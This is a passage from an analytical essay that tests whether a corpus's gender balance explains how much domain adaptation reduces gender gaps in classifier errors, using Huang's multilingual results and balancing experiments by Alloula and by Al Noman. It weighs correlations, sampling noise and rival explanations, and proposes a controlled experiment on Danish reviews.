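| Italian tweets | 31.0% | 21.1 → 17.8 (16%) | 30.9 → 25.6 (17%) | 12.9 → 12.4 (4%) |
| Portuguese tweets | 55.4% | 12.8 → 11.8 (8%) | 44.1 → 11.7 (73%) | 19.9 → 9.0 (55%) |

Huang doesn't report the correlations below, which are calculated from these published scores. The first is between the percentage improvement and a corpus's distance from an even gender split, which is 10.2 points for the English reviews and 5.4 for the Portuguese tweets. A negative correlation would support the claim.

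For BERT, the correlation is −0.86. The four corpora closest to an even split had the four largest improvements, which would happen by chance only one time in 70. This is the strongest evidence for the claim in either study. The correlation is much weaker for logistic regression (−0.24) and the RNN (−0.14). With only eight corpora, these two results are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.6, so they neither confirm the BERT result nor clearly contradict it.

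The correlation depends heavily on the Italian tweets, by far the least balanced corpus. Without them, it is −0.72 for BERT, +0.17 for logistic regression and +0.03 for the RNN. Averaging the three classifiers' scores before calculating each corpus's improvement gives a correlation of −0.50 if the Italian tweets are included and −0.04 if they are not.

The comparison also depends on whether improvement is measured in points or as a percentage. Suppose adaptation reduces a gap from 10 points to 7 in an unbalanced corpus and from 4 to 2 in a balanced one. The unbalanced corpus improves more in points (3 compared with 2), but the balanced one improves more in percentage terms (50% compared with 30%). In Huang's data, using points instead of percentages weakens the correlation for BERT from −0.86 to −0.34 and leaves almost no correlation for the other two classifiers.

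BERT may be the relevant classifier for this claim, since MoTE is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a model of the same kind, but the BERT pattern isn't specific to adaptation. Huang also masked gendered words, which involves no domain adaptation, and the resulting percentage change in BERT's score has a correlation of −0.80 with distance from an even split (−0.38 without Italian). Balance may help with debiasing in general, or both correlations may come from the unadapted BERT scores, which both calculations use as a baseline. On Italian tweets, BERT started at 12.9, compared with 21.1 for logistic regression and 30.9 for the RNN. If that 12.9 was low by luck, any method would seem to achieve little there.

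Starting scores vary between studies of the same tweets. For Spanish, Lin and colleagues measured a gap of 18.0 points in false positives alone with multilingual BERT, while Huang's score for BERT is 15.6 for false positives and false negatives together.

### Rival explanations

Gender balance is only one of the ways in which the eight corpora differ. The same calculation for other properties gives these correlations with the percentage improvement:

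| Property of the corpus | BERT | Logistic regression | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an even gender split | −0.86 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Women's share | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.55 |
| Number of texts (logarithm) | 0.18 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Distance from an even label split | −0.23 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| "Fair" score before adaptation | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.45 |

Corpus size, label imbalance and the starting score explain little of the BERT results. With logistic regression, however, corpus size appears to matter most, and with the RNN no explanation is convincing. A real effect of gender balance could depend on the classifier, but nobody has proposed a reason why it would.

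The second row raises another problem because men wrote more of the texts in seven of the eight corpora, so a more balanced corpus nearly always has a larger share of women. For BERT, women's share predicts the improvement slightly better than balance does. Only the Portuguese tweets could separate the effect of balance from that of women's share, and they come from the smallest corpus.

The French and German reviews come from the same website and have almost identical shares of women and of favourable ratings. But adaptation improved fairness by 78% in French and 43% in German for logistic regression, and by 40% and 5% for the RNN. With BERT the improvements were close, at 26% and 23%. Since the two corpora are equally balanced, the large differences for logistic regression and the RNN must come from something else, such as corpus size, language or chance.

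Women wrote 39.8% of the English reviews and 49.8% of the English tweets. BERT improved more on the balanced tweets (55%, compared with 33% on the reviews), but the other two classifiers improved slightly more on the reviews. The type of text doesn't explain the BERT pattern either, because the correlation is negative within both the reviews (−0.73) and the tweets (−0.93). Logistic regression improved by an average of 50% on reviews and 22% on tweets. Every review corpus is larger than every tweet corpus, so either size or the type of text could explain that difference.

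### What a few tweets can change

The Portuguese tweets seem to support the claim, since they are fairly gender-balanced and BERT's score fell by more than half. But the test set has only about 185 tweets, about 41 of them hateful. If women wrote the same share of hateful tweets as of all tweets, they wrote about 23 of the hateful ones and men wrote about 18.

With a false negative rate of 40% for both groups, the standard error of the gap is

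√( 0.4 × 0.6 / 23 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 18 ) = 0.154

or about 15 points. BERT's improvement in the summed score was 10.9 points.

Comparing two classifiers on the same tweets removes some of this noise. But if adapted and unadapted BERT disagree on a tenth of the hateful tweets, the standard error of the change in the gap is still about 10 points, close to the whole improvement. Huang averaged three runs, which would reduce the noise if each run used a new random test set. If all three used the same one, the noise from having so few tweets would remain.

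On this test set, even a classifier with identical true error rates for women and men would get a poor score, about 16 on average, because of chance. Chance differences average about 0.8 standard errors, which is 12 points for false negatives and, with a false positive rate of 10%, another 4 points for false positives. BERT scored 19.9 before adaptation and 9.0 after it, so these scores aren't enough to establish that there was a gap to begin with.

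The Italian result is just as fragile. Its test set has about 55 hateful tweets, roughly 17 by women and 38 by men. If the two versions of BERT differ on a tenth of them, the standard error of the change in the gap is 9 points. BERT's score fell from 12.9 to 12.4. If it had fallen to 6.5, a difference well within that error, the correlation between balance and improvement would have been −0.17 instead of −0.86.

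The Danish results are far more reliable because the test set has about 10,000 unfavourable reviews. With a false positive rate of 10%, the gender gap has a standard error of about 0.6 points. BERT's score improved by 2.2 points, which is hard to attribute to the choice of test reviews. Adaptation therefore probably did reduce the gender gap in Danish, but one reliable result isn't enough to establish that gender balance was the reason.

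### Balance in the training data and in the test data

Because Huang split each corpus at random, a balanced corpus gives both a balanced training set and a balanced test set. Balance in the training set may affect what the classifier learns, while balance in the test set affects only how precisely one can measure the gap. An apparent link between balance and improvement could come from either effect.

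In these corpora, gender balance has little effect on how precisely the gap can be estimated. The gap's standard error is 2% larger with the English reviews' share of women than with an even split, and 8% larger with the Italian tweets' share. If women wrote only 10% of the texts, it would be 67% larger. The size of the test set has a much larger effect. The Danish test set has almost 480 times as many texts as the Portuguese one, which alone makes the standard error about 22 times smaller.

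Precision affects the apparent size of an improvement as well as its reliability, so the same improvement looks larger in a large corpus, where the gap is measured more precisely. Suppose adaptation completely removes a true gap of 10 points. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the measured gap falls on average from 10 points to 0.5, an improvement of 95%. With a standard error of 15 points, it falls on average from 14.5 to 12, an improvement of only 18%.

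Lum and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in comparisons between attributes. A classifier can seem less fair across languages than across age groups merely because there are more languages, with fewer texts in each. Comparing Danish with Portuguese without accounting for test set size carries the same risk.

### Experiments that change the group shares

To isolate the effect of balance, researchers must vary it while keeping the number of texts the same. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, using the Civil Comments dataset. They trained BERT to recognise toxic comments, then trained it further on a fixed number of new comments, varying the share that mention gender from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did the same for other ways of grouping the comments and averaged nine runs for each setting.

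They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its true positive and true negative rates. The table shows how many points a group gained, according to this line, when its share rose from 0% to 100%:

| Comments grouped by | Only the last layer trained further | Whole model trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of gender | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Mention of religion | 0.0 | 3.1 |
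| Mention of race | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Mention of sexual orientation | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Year (before or after 2017) | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random assignment | −0.1 | 0.8 |

All the runs for a given grouping started from the same set of classifiers, so the table also shows how much a group's benefit from further training depends on its share of comments mentioning gender. That share made almost no difference when the researchers retrained only the last layer. It mattered somewhat more when they retrained the whole model, but even random groups gained 0.8 points.

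As one group's share grows, the other's shrinks, so the difference between their accuracies changes by twice the amount in the table. For gender, that is 4.6 points as women's share goes from 0 to 100%. The Danish and English reviews differ by only 7 points in women's share, which corresponds to a change of about 0.3 points in the accuracy gap. If accuracy changes linearly with share, the gap closes where the two groups' lines cross, which may be far from 50% if one group is harder to classify.

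Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters more if the encoder represents the groups differently. They measure this with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in the same region. If this distance is at most ε within each label, then changing the groups' shares and retraining the last layer can change a group's accuracy by at most

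2ε + the change in overall accuracy

With a distance of 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can change by at most 4 points. The bound quickly becomes loose as the distance grows. In an example with handwritten digits, the distance between digits below five and the others was 0.17, which allows a change of up to 34 points.

In their experiments, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share. When the researchers added a penalty that reduced the distance between groups by about 13%, the average gain in accuracy from a larger share fell from about 1 point to zero. They call this preliminary evidence that the distance is a cause of the sensitivity.

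For text, label proportions are a serious rival explanation. About 26% of the comments that mention race or sexual orientation are toxic, compared with about 10% of the rest, so changing the share of these comments also changes the share of toxic ones. Across the groups in Civil Comments, label imbalance and sensitivity were correlated at −0.95. Alloula and colleagues reject this explanation because it did not hold for their two medical image datasets, but that doesn't rule it out for comments.

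They group comments by whether they mention gender, not by who wrote them, and report accuracy for each group instead of gaps in false positives and false negatives. The results make it less likely that small differences in balance have a large effect, but they don't directly test the claim about Danish.

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) combined balancing with adaptation to predict which intensive care patients would die, using hospital records rather than text. They trained a network on 17,883 hospital stays, then replaced its final layers and trained the new ones on equal numbers from each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. They did not balance the outcomes.

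The median false positive rate fell from about 31% to 23% for patients with Medicare, and from 23% to 18% for those with Medicaid or other insurance. The gap between Medicare and the others shrank from 8 points to 5, while true positive rates stayed at around 80% or higher. But the new final layers were also larger, and the study did not compare them with layers trained on an equally large unbalanced sample. The improvement could come from balancing, the additional training or the larger layers.

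Small groups also limited what Al Noman and colleagues could measure. The adapted network identified 94% of deaths among Black women with Medicare, but only two of five (40%) among Black women with other insurance. With so few deaths, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from about 12% to 77%.

There are enough Danish reviews for a direct test. Researchers could draw training sets of equal size in which women wrote 10%, 30% or 50% of the reviews, keeping the mix of ratings the same within each gender. They would then train a classifier on each set with and without adaptation, and test every classifier on the same reviews. If adaptation reduced the gap more with 50% women than with 10%, corpus size, language and website could not be the reason. Repeating the experiment with smaller training sets would show how much corpus size matters.

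A test set as large as Huang's Danish one would be enough to detect moderate effects. If adaptation changes whether the classifier is right on 5% of the unfavourable reviews, the standard error of the change in the false positive gap is about 0.45 percentage points. The effect of balance is the difference between two such changes, and its standard error is about 0.6 points. The experiment could therefore detect an effect of about 1.3 points, provided there are enough training runs to average out the variation between them.
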